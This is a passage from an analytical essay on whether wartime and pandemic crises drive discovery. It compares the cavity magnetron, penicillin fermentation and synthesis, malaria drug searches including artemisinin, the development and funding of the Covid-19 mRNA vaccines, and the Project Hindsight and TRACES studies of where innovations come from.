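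Some of the staff came from other sciences. A sister laboratory at Harvard, which worked on jamming enemy radar, grew to about 800 people and retrained biologists and chemists as radar technicians. Nobody has measured how much this set back biology and chemistry.

### An exact order and old physics

Gross and Sampat say that much of radar's basic science was well known before the war, which agrees with Conant's view and with Oppenheimer's remark about exploiting the known. The magnetron fits this description as far as its physics goes, since Hertz had worked out how his loop behaved half a century earlier.

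The term "known technology" fits less well if "known" means that specialists knew how to do the job. They agreed on the goal, but most of the Birmingham team thought the klystron was the way to reach it. No one fully understood how magnetrons worked, either. Randall and Boot said they were lucky not to have had time to read all the papers, because the competing theories would have confused them.

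The magnetron therefore shows that a crisis can produce a decisive new component as well as more copies of an existing one, though it doesn't refute the strict claim that crises never supply a missing principle. The invention was possible because the physics already existed and the need was exact enough for a single test to show whether a valve met it. Oliphant's order specified the power and wavelength but not the method, so two physicists whose side project had failed were free to try something else.

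## Penicillin and malaria drugs: production, synthesis and search compared

OSRD's medical committee worked on three problems at the same time: growing enough penicillin in mould, making penicillin from simple chemicals, and finding a better drug against malaria. Solutions to these problems took much longer to test than Randall and Boot's valve, which they could test by switching it on. The three efforts were equally urgent and had many of the same people in charge, but the problems differed in kind. Growing penicillin mainly required scaling up production, chemists lacked knowledge essential to synthesis, and the malaria programme was a directed search.

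### Growing penicillin in tanks

When Fleming reported penicillin in 1929, he mentioned only in passing that it might be used as a medicine. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his assistants could not isolate the unstable substance, and its main use at first seemed to be separating different bacteria in the laboratory. The Oxford team that purified it needed up to 500 litres of mould culture a week for its tests, and grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection from a scratch. He improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died.

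The Oxford mould grew on the surface of a broth, so doubling the output meant doubling the number of trays. Growing it throughout a deep tank would be far more efficient, but the Oxford strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged. In the summer of 1941 the team's leader, Howard Florey, and his colleague Norman Heatley took the problem to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation.

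The Peoria scientists first changed what they fed the mould. Andrew Moyer replaced sucrose with lactose, then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of maize milling that the laboratory was trying to find a use for. The liquor raised the yield about tenfold. George Merck, the head of the drug company Merck, had doubted that fermentation could supply enough penicillin. When he heard the Peoria results at a meeting ten days after Pearl Harbor, he said that if his own laboratories could confirm them, industry would make the kilogram Florey wanted.

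The laboratory also looked for a better mould. Kenneth Raper's group tested strains until it found one that produced acceptable amounts of penicillin when submerged, and people sent soil samples to Peoria from around the world. The most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe from a local fruit market. Researchers at the Carnegie Institution exposed it to X-rays, which biologists had known since the 1920s could cause mutations, and selected a better mutant. A group in Wisconsin then improved that mutant with ultraviolet light.

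The tanks created new problems. The mould needs air, but bubbling air through corn-steep liquor made it foam badly until the drug company Squibb found an additive that prevented this. Engineers also had to design new ways to cool and stir the tanks. Time's mid-1944 article *Penicillin Production* reports that stray bacteria could destroy all the penicillin in a batch within three hours. But the tanks cut the growing time from six days to three.

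Pfizer had been making citric acid since 1923 by growing a different mould from the one that produces penicillin in deep tanks, according to Swann (1983), *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*. This experience gave it a head start, and in March 1944 it opened the first large plant for making penicillin in deep tanks, in a former ice factory in Brooklyn. The plant had 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons (about 34,000 litres) each, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

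Gross and Sampat report that American penicillin output rose from 425 million units a month in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, about 1,500 times as much. The first date is almost certainly wrong, because American plants made 21 billion units in 1943, an average of 1.75 billion a month, and output was climbing steeply. HistoryNet reports that they made as much in July 1943 as in the previous six months together. Time reports 100 billion units for May 1944, 250 times the figure for a year earlier, which puts May 1943 at 400 million. The 1,500-fold rise therefore probably took about two years rather than eighteen months.

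At roughly a million units per patient, the plants' monthly output of penicillin rose from enough to treat about 400 patients to enough for about 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar.

Each step used a procedure that fermentation scientists already knew. But in 1941 nobody knew whether any strain would grow well in tanks, so even this production problem involved a small directed search.

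The Germans had the same need but made very little penicillin. Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, writes that the Hoechst dye works began researching it in 1942, but by the Normandy landings could make only enough to dust on superficial wounds. He thinks a leading reason was Germany's commitment to the sulphonamides, an earlier group of antibacterial drugs that German chemists had developed. Wartime secrecy probably mattered too, since the Germans could not get Peoria's best strains.

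### A molecule nobody could draw

OSRD's leaders hoped that chemists would make these tanks unnecessary. Besides the chemists' optimism, Short gives two reasons for pursuing synthesis alongside fermentation. The mould cultures were often contaminated, and low yields made the drug expensive. A gram of crude material cost at least $100 and was only about 5% penicillin, so a gram of pure penicillin cost around $2,000.

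Chemists were trying to synthesise penicillin without knowing which elements it contained. According to Swann, chemists at Oxford left sulphur, which penicillin does contain, out of their formulas even after one of their own tests pointed to it, perhaps because earlier publications had ruled it out. In September 1943 a trade newspaper reported that chemists doubted whether pure penicillin contained nitrogen, which it also does. The work was harder because the Oxford and American laboratories were producing slightly different penicillins. Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* (December 1943) reported that synthesis was not yet possible because the drug's composition was still unknown.

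Late in 1943, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed that penicillin contained a beta-lactam, a ring of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. Merck's chemists could not confirm this, and others preferred a structure with two five-membered rings joined by a single bond. The bonds in a four-membered ring meet at about 90 degrees, a much tighter angle than normal, so the ring is strained and opens easily, which explains much of penicillin's instability. By January 1945, Dorothy Hodgkin and her colleagues had confirmed the beta-lactam structure with X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays.

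Chemists did synthesise penicillin during the war, but only in traces. Swann cites a Merck report from January 1944 on a reaction that produced the drug, and an Oxford group got a similar result two months later. By December 1945 there was still no practical process for synthesising it, and the US government withdrew its support.

### Out of reach or out of time?

Once chemists knew penicillin's structure, they still had to work out how to build it. They had to close its strained ring, but the usual methods for making that kind of bond were harsh enough to break the ring open again. John Sheehan, who had worked on purifying penicillin at Merck during the war, compared the task to "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards". According to *UM Does Big Things*, most of the failures occurred because nobody had yet discovered the reactions needed.

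*John Clark Sheehan* (Corey and Roberts, 1995) recounts that Sheehan began trying to synthesize penicillin at MIT in 1948, when factories were already making plenty of it and no other leading chemist saw any reason to try. His group developed several new methods. The most important for penicillin used carbodiimides, reagents that can join two parts of a molecule at room temperature by removing water. This was gentle enough to close the ring, and in 1957 the group completed the first full synthesis of a penicillin.

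A small group with no deadline succeeded where more than a thousand chemists had failed in an emergency. Levin and Maas would expect this of a problem with a small surface area, which extra staff do little to solve.

The contrast isn't quite fair to the wartime chemists. Sheehan had nine years, and he started with the right structure and a long record of what hadn't worked. OSRD's advisory committee recommended its contractors only in November 1943, so the coordinated American programme lasted about two years. For more than half of that time, chemists were still arguing about the structure. A thousand chemists might have found a gentler reaction by 1950 if anyone had paid them to continue. The figure of a thousand is also uncertain, since Swann takes it from Sheehan himself.

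Swann disputes that the programme was a failure. In a passage that Sampat quotes, he argues that it "paved the way" for the synthesis of penicillins in the 1950s and for the valuable drugs that followed. One intermediate in Sheehan's synthesis was 6-aminopenicillanic acid, the core of the penicillin molecule without its side chain. By attaching different side chains to this core, chemists could make penicillins effective against bacteria that tolerated the original.

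He has a good case about the structure, which wartime research established. The chemists also recorded their failures in a volume of more than a thousand pages that anyone could consult. But the reaction that closed the ring came from peacetime research. Sheehan's route to the core was also too impractical for manufacturing these drugs, so manufacturers obtained the core by fermentation.

### Fourteen thousand compounds against malaria

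Quinine, then the usual treatment for malaria, comes from tree bark, and the United States lost nearly all its supply when Japan seized Java in 1942. General Douglas MacArthur complained that for every division facing the enemy, he had to count on a second division in hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. Sampat reports that the medical committee spent over 20% of its budget on the search for malaria drugs and about 8% on buying penicillin for trials.

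The Allies already had a substitute in atabrine, the German drug developed between the wars. Soldiers disliked it because it discoloured their skin, upset their stomachs and was said to reduce their virility. Some people suspected that the German patent contained deliberately misleading instructions, which would explain why the American version seemed so unpleasant. The committee therefore funded both studies of atabrine and a search for a better drug.

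Companies and universities supplied compounds, sometimes on condition that the details stay confidential. Laboratories tested them on infected animals, and a central survey catalogued the results so that researchers did not repeat each other's work or leave large gaps. Only about 80 of the programme's 14,000 compounds reached human testing.

More money helps a search like this even if nobody has a new idea. Suppose each compound has the same small chance *p* of being a good drug. The chance of finding at least one among *n* compounds is then:

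chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one compound in 10,000 is good, testing 1,400 gives a 13% chance of success and testing 14,000 gives 75%. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that each compound is an independent try, but in practice chemists test families of similar molecules. If none of those families contains a good drug, the chance of success per compound, *p*, is zero, and a bigger programme will cost more and still fail.

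The American programme found a very good drug, chloroquine, but too late to help during the war. It soon became the main treatment for malaria. Chemists at the German company I.G. Farben had already made chloroquine in 1934 but set it aside as too toxic, and the American search showed that they had been wrong about its toxicity.

The troops ended up taking atabrine. Researchers found that it was relatively non-toxic after all and worked out how to dose it. MacArthur insisted that his men use it, and by 1944 far fewer of them were catching malaria. Sampat quotes OSRD's historian, James Phinney Baxter, who thought the quinine shortage would have seemed "a subject of no concern" in 1941 if people had known then what they knew about atabrine in 1944. The most useful wartime research on malaria drugs was therefore about how to use one that doctors already had. Researchers hoped for the same result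 when they screened existing drugs against Covid-19.

### Why the comparison is rough

Three programmes in one war are too few to establish the pattern they suggest, that urgency works for production, partly works for search and does not work when knowledge is missing. The two penicillin programmes were also not independent of each other.

It isn't clear whether synthesis or natural penicillin got more research money. Sampat says the committee funded synthesis more substantially, but Gross and Sampat say it gave several leading firms token contracts with no money attached, because they were already doing the research. Most of the fermentation money went into plants, which cost about $30 million, and the companies paid nearly three-quarters of that.

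The penicillin programmes also hindered each other. Chemists studying penicillin needed supplies of it, as did doctors running trials on patients. Some companies may have put off building fermentation plants because a successful synthesis would have made them worthless. Fermentation then produced so much penicillin that there was little reason to finish the synthesis. If fermentation had failed, the government would presumably have pushed the chemists harder and for longer.

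The difference in difficulty between the malaria and penicillin programmes was also partly luck. The malaria researchers could fall back on atabrine. If atabrine had been as toxic as people feared, the same search would look like a wartime failure.

### Project 523 and artemisinin

Two decades later, another war led to a malaria drug unlike any then known. By the 1960s malaria parasites in Southeast Asia had become resistant to chloroquine, and the disease was disabling large numbers of soldiers on both sides of the Vietnam War. North Vietnam asked China for help, and China set up a secret military research programme called Project 523, after the date of its first meeting, 23 May 1967. Hundreds of scientists eventually worked on it.

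Some of them tested synthetic chemicals, and others searched traditional Chinese medicine. Tu Youyou, a researcher at the Academy of Traditional Chinese Medicine in Beijing, joined in 1969. By her own account, her team collected about 2,000 remedies and tested about 380 extracts from 200 herbs on mice with malaria. An extract of sweet wormwood looked promising, but the team could not reproduce the result.

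Tu went back to the old texts, including a fourth-century handbook in which the physician Ge Hong told patients with fevers to soak the plant in water, wring it out and drink the juice. The recipe did not mention boiling, so Tu suspected that heat was destroying the active substance. She switched to extracting it with ether, which boils at only 35 °C. In October 1971 the new extract cleared the parasites from every infected mouse. Her team isolated the substance, artemisinin, in 1972, and Chinese chemists worked out its structure over the next few years.

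Quinine, atabrine and chloroquine are all built around flat rings containing nitrogen. Artemisinin contains no nitrogen, and its effect depends on a peroxide bridge, which is two oxygen atoms joined to each other. Nobody had known that a molecule like this could kill malaria parasites, and chemists varying the older drugs would have been very unlikely to arrive at it. The US Army screened more than 200,000 compounds in roughly the same period, and its best-known result was mefloquine, a chemical relative of quinine. The Chinese researchers seem to have succeeded more because of where they looked than because of how many compounds they tried.

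Artemisinin is a good counterexample to the claim that crises never lead to discoveries, because a programme set up for a war found a fact of nature that no scientist had known. Ge Hong knew sixteen centuries earlier that a plant helped with fevers, but many plants are supposed to do that, and the mouse tests were needed to show which of the old remedies worked.

Artemisinin is weaker evidence against the view that crisis research depends on principles scientists already have. Project 523 was a directed search, and Tu's team relied on animal tests, solvents and a list of candidates, much as OSRD's chemists had. Artemisinin also came too late to make much difference in Vietnam. The drugs China sent there during the war were mostly combinations of older ones.

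Project 523 is stronger evidence that a crisis can bring a discovery forward. The Cultural Revolution had shut down much of Chinese science by 1967, and the project's military priority allowed its researchers to keep working. Without the war, probably no one would have been testing wormwood on mice in 1971. Even so, most malaria patients waited a long time to benefit. The World Health Organization began recommending artemisinin-based combinations for resistant malaria in 2001, thirty years after Tu's successful extract.

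## The Covid-19 vaccines: what existed before January 2020

The first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months, whereas artemisinin took decades to reach most patients. Chinese researchers posted the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and in December the United States authorised two vaccines, one from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech and one from the American company Moderna. Gross and Sampat note that the previous record for developing a vaccine was four years.

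Scientists had worked out every essential part of both vaccines except the genetic sequence before the virus appeared. The vaccines could easily seem like inventions of the crisis because they use messenger RNA (mRNA), and regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine before.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

A vaccine exposes the immune system to part of a virus, or to a harmless version of it, so that the body can prepare its defences before an infection. Manufacturers of older vaccines grow viruses or viral proteins in large cell cultures. The Nobel Assembly (2023), which awarded that year's medicine prize for work on mRNA, explains that the resources this requires limit how quickly anyone can respond to an outbreak. An mRNA vaccine gets the patient's own cells to make the viral protein instead.

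1. Researchers choose a protein on the surface of the virus and write out the instructions for making it as a strand of mRNA, the molecule that normally carries instructions from a cell's DNA to its protein-making machinery.
2. They produce many copies of the strand in a test tube, without needing living cells or the virus.
3. They wrap the copies in tiny particles of fat, which protect the mRNA and help it get into cells.
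4. After the injection, the patient's cells read the mRNA and make the viral protein for a short time. According to *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19*, the mRNA does this without entering the nucleus, where the cell keeps its DNA.
5. The immune system reacts to the protein and is then better prepared for the virus.

The first step is the main one that changes from one disease to another. A company that has learned to make, wrap and inject one mRNA vaccine can reuse most of that knowledge for the next, so earlier work on other diseases was very useful in 2020.

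### Dating the parts

Researchers first made mRNA in a test tube with a purified enzyme in 1984, according to *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*. Getting it into cells was harder, because enzymes that destroy RNA are everywhere in the body. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) dates the first mixtures of mRNA and liposomes, which are hollow spheres of fat, to 1978. In 1989, researchers used liposomes to deliver mRNA into cultured cells, and the cells made the enzyme that the mRNA coded for. *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science* (Casadevall, 2021) calls this a key discovery in the development of the vaccines. In 1993, mRNA for an influenza protein produced an immune response in mice.

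Casadevall thinks the fat particles may be the most underrated part of the vaccines' development, because making them suitable for mRNA took decades of hard experimental work. Researchers developed a version with four ingredients in 2001. In 2018 patisiran became the first approved drug to use such particles, according to *Vaccines' New Era-RNA Vaccine*. Its approval showed that the particles could deliver RNA to patients, but it didn't show that an mRNA vaccine would work, because patisiran contains a short gene-silencing RNA rather than mRNA.

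The immune system was another obstacle. Many viruses have genes made of RNA, so the body treats unfamiliar RNA as a sign of infection. It responds with inflammation and can shut down the protein production the vaccine depends on. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, had struggled since the early 1990s to convince funders that mRNA could be useful as a medicine. She and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that dendritic cells, which help start immune responses, reacted to mRNA made in a test tube but not to mRNA from mammals.

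RNA is built from four chemical units called bases. Mammalian cells chemically modify many of the bases in their RNA, but mRNA made in a test tube had no modifications. Karikó and Weissman made several variants of mRNA, each with different modified bases, and gave them to dendritic cells. In 2005 they reported that the modifications almost eliminated the inflammatory response, and in 2008 and 2010 they showed that modified mRNA also led cells to make much more protein.

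The 2005 discovery that chemically modified mRNA causes less inflammation is probably the closest thing to a conceptual breakthrough in the history of these vaccines. Before then, a larger programme using unmodified mRNA might well have kept running into the same problem. Two researchers found the solution by following up a puzzle fifteen years before the pandemic, when one of them could hardly get funding.

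The vaccine also has to present the immune system with the right protein in the right shape. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell, and the best target for antibodies is its shape before fusion. Researchers learned this from a different virus, respiratory syncytial virus, which infects the lungs. A vaccine against that virus had failed in 1966, and in 2013 researchers found that the shape of its own fusion protein before fusion was the better target.

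In 2017 some of the same researchers stabilised the spike of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). They replaced two of its amino acids with proline, a rigid amino acid that holds the spike in its earlier shape. Most of the approved Covid-19 vaccines use this design, according to *Proscan*. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a 2019 review, had already reported that the stabilised spike produced a broader and more potent antibody response than the natural one.

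Companies had also begun testing mRNA vaccines in people. The German company CureVac began a small trial of a rabies vaccine in 2013, and Moderna began one of an influenza vaccine in 2015. Pfizer and BioNTech had been working together on influenza since 2018, according to *Breaking the mold with RNA*.

Some of this work was a response to earlier emergencies. Casadevall credits the 2003 SARS outbreak, and later MERS, with prompting a great deal of research on coronaviruses. The largest single pre-2020 US award that Lalani and colleagues found went to Moderna in 2016 for a vaccine against Zika, which was then spreading through the Americas.

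### From sequence to authorisation

Once the sequence was public, designers could make the same two changes to the new spike that they had made to the MERS spike. According to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, a preprint about Moderna's vaccine, manufacturing began immediately.

Developers normally test a vaccine in animals and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests doses and immune responses in a larger group, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies usually wait for good results from one stage before paying for the next. In 2020 the stages overlapped. In March, Moderna was testing its vaccine in animals while making batches for people. A phase 2 trial was already under way when the preprint showing that the vaccine protected mice came out.

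The review *SARS-CoV-2* reports that Moderna's phase 1 results covered 45 healthy adults and that phase 3 started on 27 July. Phase 3 enrolled 30,000 people, according to the review *mRNA vaccines*. Regulators authorised the vaccine less than five months after phase 3 began.

The US government decided what to fund before the trial results were in. In February 2020 the White House adviser Peter Navarro called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, with "multiple shots on goal". Operation Warp Speed, the programme that followed, supported eight vaccines based on several technologies, much as the wartime government had paid for five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. It also paid for factories and for doses that it would have had to throw away if the trials had failed.

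Gross and Sampat explain that the government reduced the companies' risk further by promising to buy large quantities if a vaccine worked. Economists had long proposed something similar, but their schemes would have paid any company that succeeded. Warp Speed negotiated with particular companies, so it had to guess which ones were likely to succeed.

The pandemic itself also made the trials faster, because a phase 3 trial can't finish until enough volunteers have caught the disease. If equal numbers receive the vaccine and a placebo, then:

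efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group)

For example, 5 cases among the vaccinated and 100 in the placebo group would mean an efficacy of 95%, roughly what both mRNA vaccines achieved. The time needed to collect the cases is about:

months = placebo cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month)

Suppose, for illustration, that a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo. That takes two months if 0.5% of them fall ill each month, but twenty if only 0.05% do. A severe outbreak can therefore save more time than any reorganisation of the trial.

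mRNA was not the only technology that moved fast. By June 2021 the United States had also authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses a harmless virus to carry the spike's genetic instructions into cells. If both mRNA vaccines had failed, there would probably still have been a vaccine in 2021. The overlapping stages, advance spending and high infection rates evidently helped more than one kind of vaccine.

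### The money before and after 2020

Lalani and colleagues tried to measure how much US public money went directly into the mRNA vaccines. They started from four indispensable inventions: the fat particles, modified mRNA, the stabilised spike and the technology for using mRNA as a vaccine. They then listed the scientists behind these inventions and searched for National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants that had supported the work. Only 34 grants qualified as directly related. They also counted spending by the Department of Defense and BARDA, an agency that pays for medical products for emergencies.

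| Purpose | 1985–2019 ($ million) | January 2020–March 2022 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and translational science | 89 | 50 |
| Clinical trials | 27 | 2,258 |
| Vaccine development, including some trials and manufacturing | 220 | – |
| Manufacturing capacity | – | 58 |
| Buying doses | – | 29,210 |
| Total | 337 | 31,575 |

The amounts are in 2022 dollars, and rounding explains the small differences in the totals.

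About 1% of the money came before 2020, and most of the rest bought about two billion doses. The cost of doses depends on how many people need vaccinating and what the companies charge, rather than on how hard the vaccine was to invent, so the 1% figure is weak evidence that the vaccines owed little to earlier work. Without those purchases, the share from before 2020 is about 12%.

Even 12% is a poor measure of how much the vaccines depended on earlier research. Each part was needed for the others to be useful, so their contributions can't simply be added together. Without a way to deliver the mRNA, spending another $2 billion on trials would not have helped. The government spent heavily on trials in 2020 because it already had good candidates to test.

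Lalani and colleagues also say that $337 million is likely a substantial underestimate, because it leaves out private investment and spending by other governments, including Canada, which paid for much of the work on fat particles. They classed another $5.9 billion of NIH grants as indirectly related but didn't review those grants' abstracts. An earlier study that used broader search terms put the NIH's spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million.

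The method is also limited because it starts from the inventions that turned out to matter. Casadevall thinks almost certainly nobody could have predicted which of the thousands of earlier papers would make such a quick response possible. Funders had to pay for a great deal of other research to get the few results that the vaccines used. The full cost of being ready was therefore much higher than $337 million, although much of that other research was worth doing for different reasons.

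### How much time the pandemic saved

People who credit the pandemic with the vaccines can point out that all the main parts of an mRNA vaccine were available by 2018, yet no such vaccine was on the market two years later. *Technological breakthroughs and advancements in the application of mRNA vaccines* notes that many candidates had been tested in laboratories and clinical trials over a long period, but none had reached practical use.

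Experts had good reason to be cautious in early 2020. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a March review, warned that setting quality standards and evaluating safety might take longer because no mRNA vaccine had yet been sold. At the end of April, a New York Times editorial said a vaccine probably wouldn't arrive "any time soon".

Nobody knew that an mRNA vaccine could protect large numbers of people from a disease until the phase 3 results came in. The pandemic produced that extremely valuable evidence, but it showed that a known method worked rather than establishing a new principle. Specialists already knew in January 2020 what they had to make and how to test it, so the vaccines were within reach. Clancy likewise says Covid-19 provided the impetus to turn existing knowledge into vaccines, and that these efforts had begun before the pandemic.

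It is harder to say whether the pandemic led to the invention of mRNA vaccines, because the answer depends on what counts as a first working version. CureVac's rabies vaccine had produced working antibodies in people before the pandemic, but no mRNA vaccine was proven to prevent human disease until 2020.

The crisis did lead to at least one new design. After studying the structure of the new virus's spike, researchers found four more places where proline would stabilise it. Many later studies have used the resulting version, HexaPro. It improved on the idea from 2017, but Moderna's vaccine worked without it.

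It is hard to estimate how much the pandemic sped up mRNA vaccines, partly because nobody would have needed a Covid-19 vaccine without Covid-19. A better question is when regulators would otherwise have licensed the first mRNA vaccine against any disease. By the late 2010s companies were testing mRNA vaccines against Zika and cytomegalovirus in people, according to *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines*. One of these vaccines might have succeeded later in the 2020s, in which case the pandemic brought the first licence forward by several years rather than decades. This is a guess, and a few failed trials or reluctant investors could have made the wait much longer.

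MERS gives some idea of how vaccine development can go without a large emergency. Scientists identified the virus in 2012 and had stabilised its spike protein by 2017, and some companies pursued mRNA vaccines against it. Yet *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, a study from February 2026, reports that there was still no approved vaccine. This supports Ruttan's view that a technology can stall for a long time until someone pays for the next step.

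But MERS probably exaggerates the delay for mRNA vaccines in general. The world had recorded only 2,627 confirmed cases, about 200 a year. A MERS vaccine would therefore have had few customers, and a trial like Moderna's would have taken far too long to collect enough infections, whereas an influenza vaccine would have had neither problem.

### Why HIV is different

Urgency and money have not been enough to produce an HIV vaccine. Lalani and colleagues cite a study of repeated setbacks in HIV vaccine development from 2000 to 2019, when funders spent about $15 billion. That is roughly six times what the US government spent on research and development for the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines during the pandemic.

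HIV mutates so quickly that its surface proteins vary widely, and antibodies that recognise one version often miss others. Casadevall wrote in 2021 that this variability had prevented a successful vaccine. The main obstacle was that researchers didn't know which antigen would prompt antibodies against many versions of the virus. Delivery was less of a problem, since they had already tried mRNA against HIV.

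Vaccine designers had much better information about coronaviruses than about HIV. In the 1980s, experiments on a coronavirus that infects birds had shown that antibodies against its spike protein could neutralise the virus. Most people who caught Covid-19 also recovered, which showed that the immune system could clear the virus, whereas it almost never clears HIV.

The comparison is an imperfect test of what a crisis can do, because funders spread the HIV money over two decades and nobody ran a programme as concentrated as Warp Speed. A bigger effort might have produced an HIV vaccine by now. But as with the malaria drugs, testing more candidates at once helps only if at least one of them can work, and large factories help only once there is a vaccine to make.

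Spending on research in response to the HIV emergency did not produce an HIV vaccine. But according to the study that Lalani and colleagues cite, the research laid the groundwork for the Covid-19 vaccines, so the spending helped to produce them quickly.

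## What weapon histories, clinical trials and productivity data show

Historians write about the atomic bomb, penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines because they mattered so much, so these cases may not be typical of what crises produce. Other researchers have counted large numbers of inventions, trials, patents or factories, so their results depend less on the choice of examples.

### Where new weapons got their ideas

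In the 1960s the US Defense Department tried to find out how much its new weapons owed to the research it had paid for since the Second World War. The *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes the method. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 systems, including missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft, and listed what was new in each compared with the equipment it replaced. They then asked the engineers where each idea had come from and traced it from person to person to its originator.

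*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) documented 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. It classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. It reported that only about a tenth of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the older weapons. It credited 0.3% of events, or about two of the 710, to undirected science, which is research done out of curiosity and not to solve an assigned problem.

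Most improvements came from combining many small advances. Five to seven advances made a howitzer much lighter and extended its range by about 40%, while a naval mine ten times as effective as its predecessor took more than 100.

The teams gave every event equal weight, arguing that a transistor would do little for a missile's computer if the other parts were still large and heavy. This shows that the computer needed all its parts, but not that each part was equally hard to develop. If one event in a hundred was a new principle that made the other 99 worth doing, it would still count as 1%. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering thought the pattern it had found, of many small contributions, would probably not hold for the first atomic bomb, which apparently resulted from a few discoveries by physicists.

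The counting seems to have been fairly reliable. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately and got essentially the same results for who had paid for the research and what it had cost, even though one team covered almost 40% more events than the other.

### How far back to look

The tiny share for undirected science depends heavily on what the teams counted. They generally traced a technology back only to the time of the older weapon, or to about 1945 if the older weapon hadn't used it, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. They also ignored whatever the old and new weapons had in common. Radars from 1945 and 1960 both depend on James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century theory of electromagnetism, so Maxwell got no credit for the newer one.

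The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a rival study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules for study). Its researchers looked back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the computers of the early 1950s.

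They classed about 70% of the key events as research that people did without any particular application in mind. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Research aimed at a specific application came later:

| Years before the innovation | Undirected research already done | Application-oriented research already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

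These figures allow a rough test of how much the look-back period matters. Suppose an innovation has 100 key events, of which 70 are undirected research and the other 30 follow the timing in the last column. Looking back only 20 years would miss 49 of the 70 undirected events but only about 11 of the others, reducing the share of undirected research from 70% to a little over half. With a ten-year limit, the share falls to just under half.

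A short look-back period makes undirected research look much less important, but it can't by itself account for the gap between 70% and 0.3%. The studies also covered different subjects, since Hindsight examined better versions of existing weapons and TRACES chose new devices and methods. They classified research differently, too. A chemist who made a new magnetic material would probably count as doing technology under Hindsight's rules, but could count as doing undirected research in TRACES if she had no use for it in mind. Each sponsor also had an interest in the result. The Pentagon wanted useful weapons research, and the National Science Foundation wanted support for basic science.

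A historian could accurately trace the cavity magnetron to either practical work or basic research, depending on how far back the history starts. A historian who compared wartime airborne radar with the sets it replaced would credit Randall and Boot's copper block and the French cathode coating, both of which came from people working on practical valves. One who went back to the 1880s would start with Hertz, who was studying the nature of electromagnetic waves.

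Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They also found that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to become a working part of a weapon.

These delays support Conant's view of wartime research. The Pentagon's final report puts the usual delay at about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem and at 20 years or more for some undirected research. Both are longer than the Second World War lasted. But these delays are from Cold War projects, most of which were less urgent than wartime ones.

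### What hurried engineers left out

One of the 20 systems, the Polaris A-1, is more directly relevant to crises. It was the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, developed on a very tight schedule and introduced in 1960. It greatly increased what the fleet could do, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that it used "surprisingly little really new technology". The launch tubes relied on torpedo technology from before 1945, and part of the shock protection system came from the gear that stops aircraft on carriers. The office thought the schedule was partly responsible, because it left no time for technology that was slow to develop. A later version, the A-3, used much more new technology.

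This fits the view that crises draw on existing knowledge. But it is only one missile, and the engineers might have made similar choices even with more time if the old technology worked well enough.

Other weapons in the study show how hard it is to know whether a technology is within reach. The military began developing at least three of them (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft) after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41% of the events for Lance, and 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile, occurred after development had started. The designers had extrapolated from what they knew, and they had to extrapolate further for more advanced weapons.

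The engineers still finished these weapons by doing the missing research along the way. This shows that a project can need a lot of new knowledge even when experts think it needs none. It doesn't show that the engineers found missing principles, since nearly all the events were technological.

Hindsight also provides evidence that need affects what people work on. Sherwin and Isenson reported that a recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events. But the figure doesn't show how often need leads to success, because the teams started from finished weapons. A random sample of research projects would also have included failed attempts to meet a defence need.

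### Covid-19 trials, patents and papers

Studies of the pandemic can include failures because researchers have to register trials before they know the results. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), whose work Clancy describes, found that the total number of new clinical trials across all diseases rose sharply once the scale of the pandemic became clear. Trials related to Covid-19 made up essentially all of the increase.

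This suggests that the pandemic added to medical research rather than only diverting it. But counting new trials can't show whether existing trials for cancer or heart disease slowed down or lost patients. It also gives a trial with 40 patients the same weight as one with 30,000.

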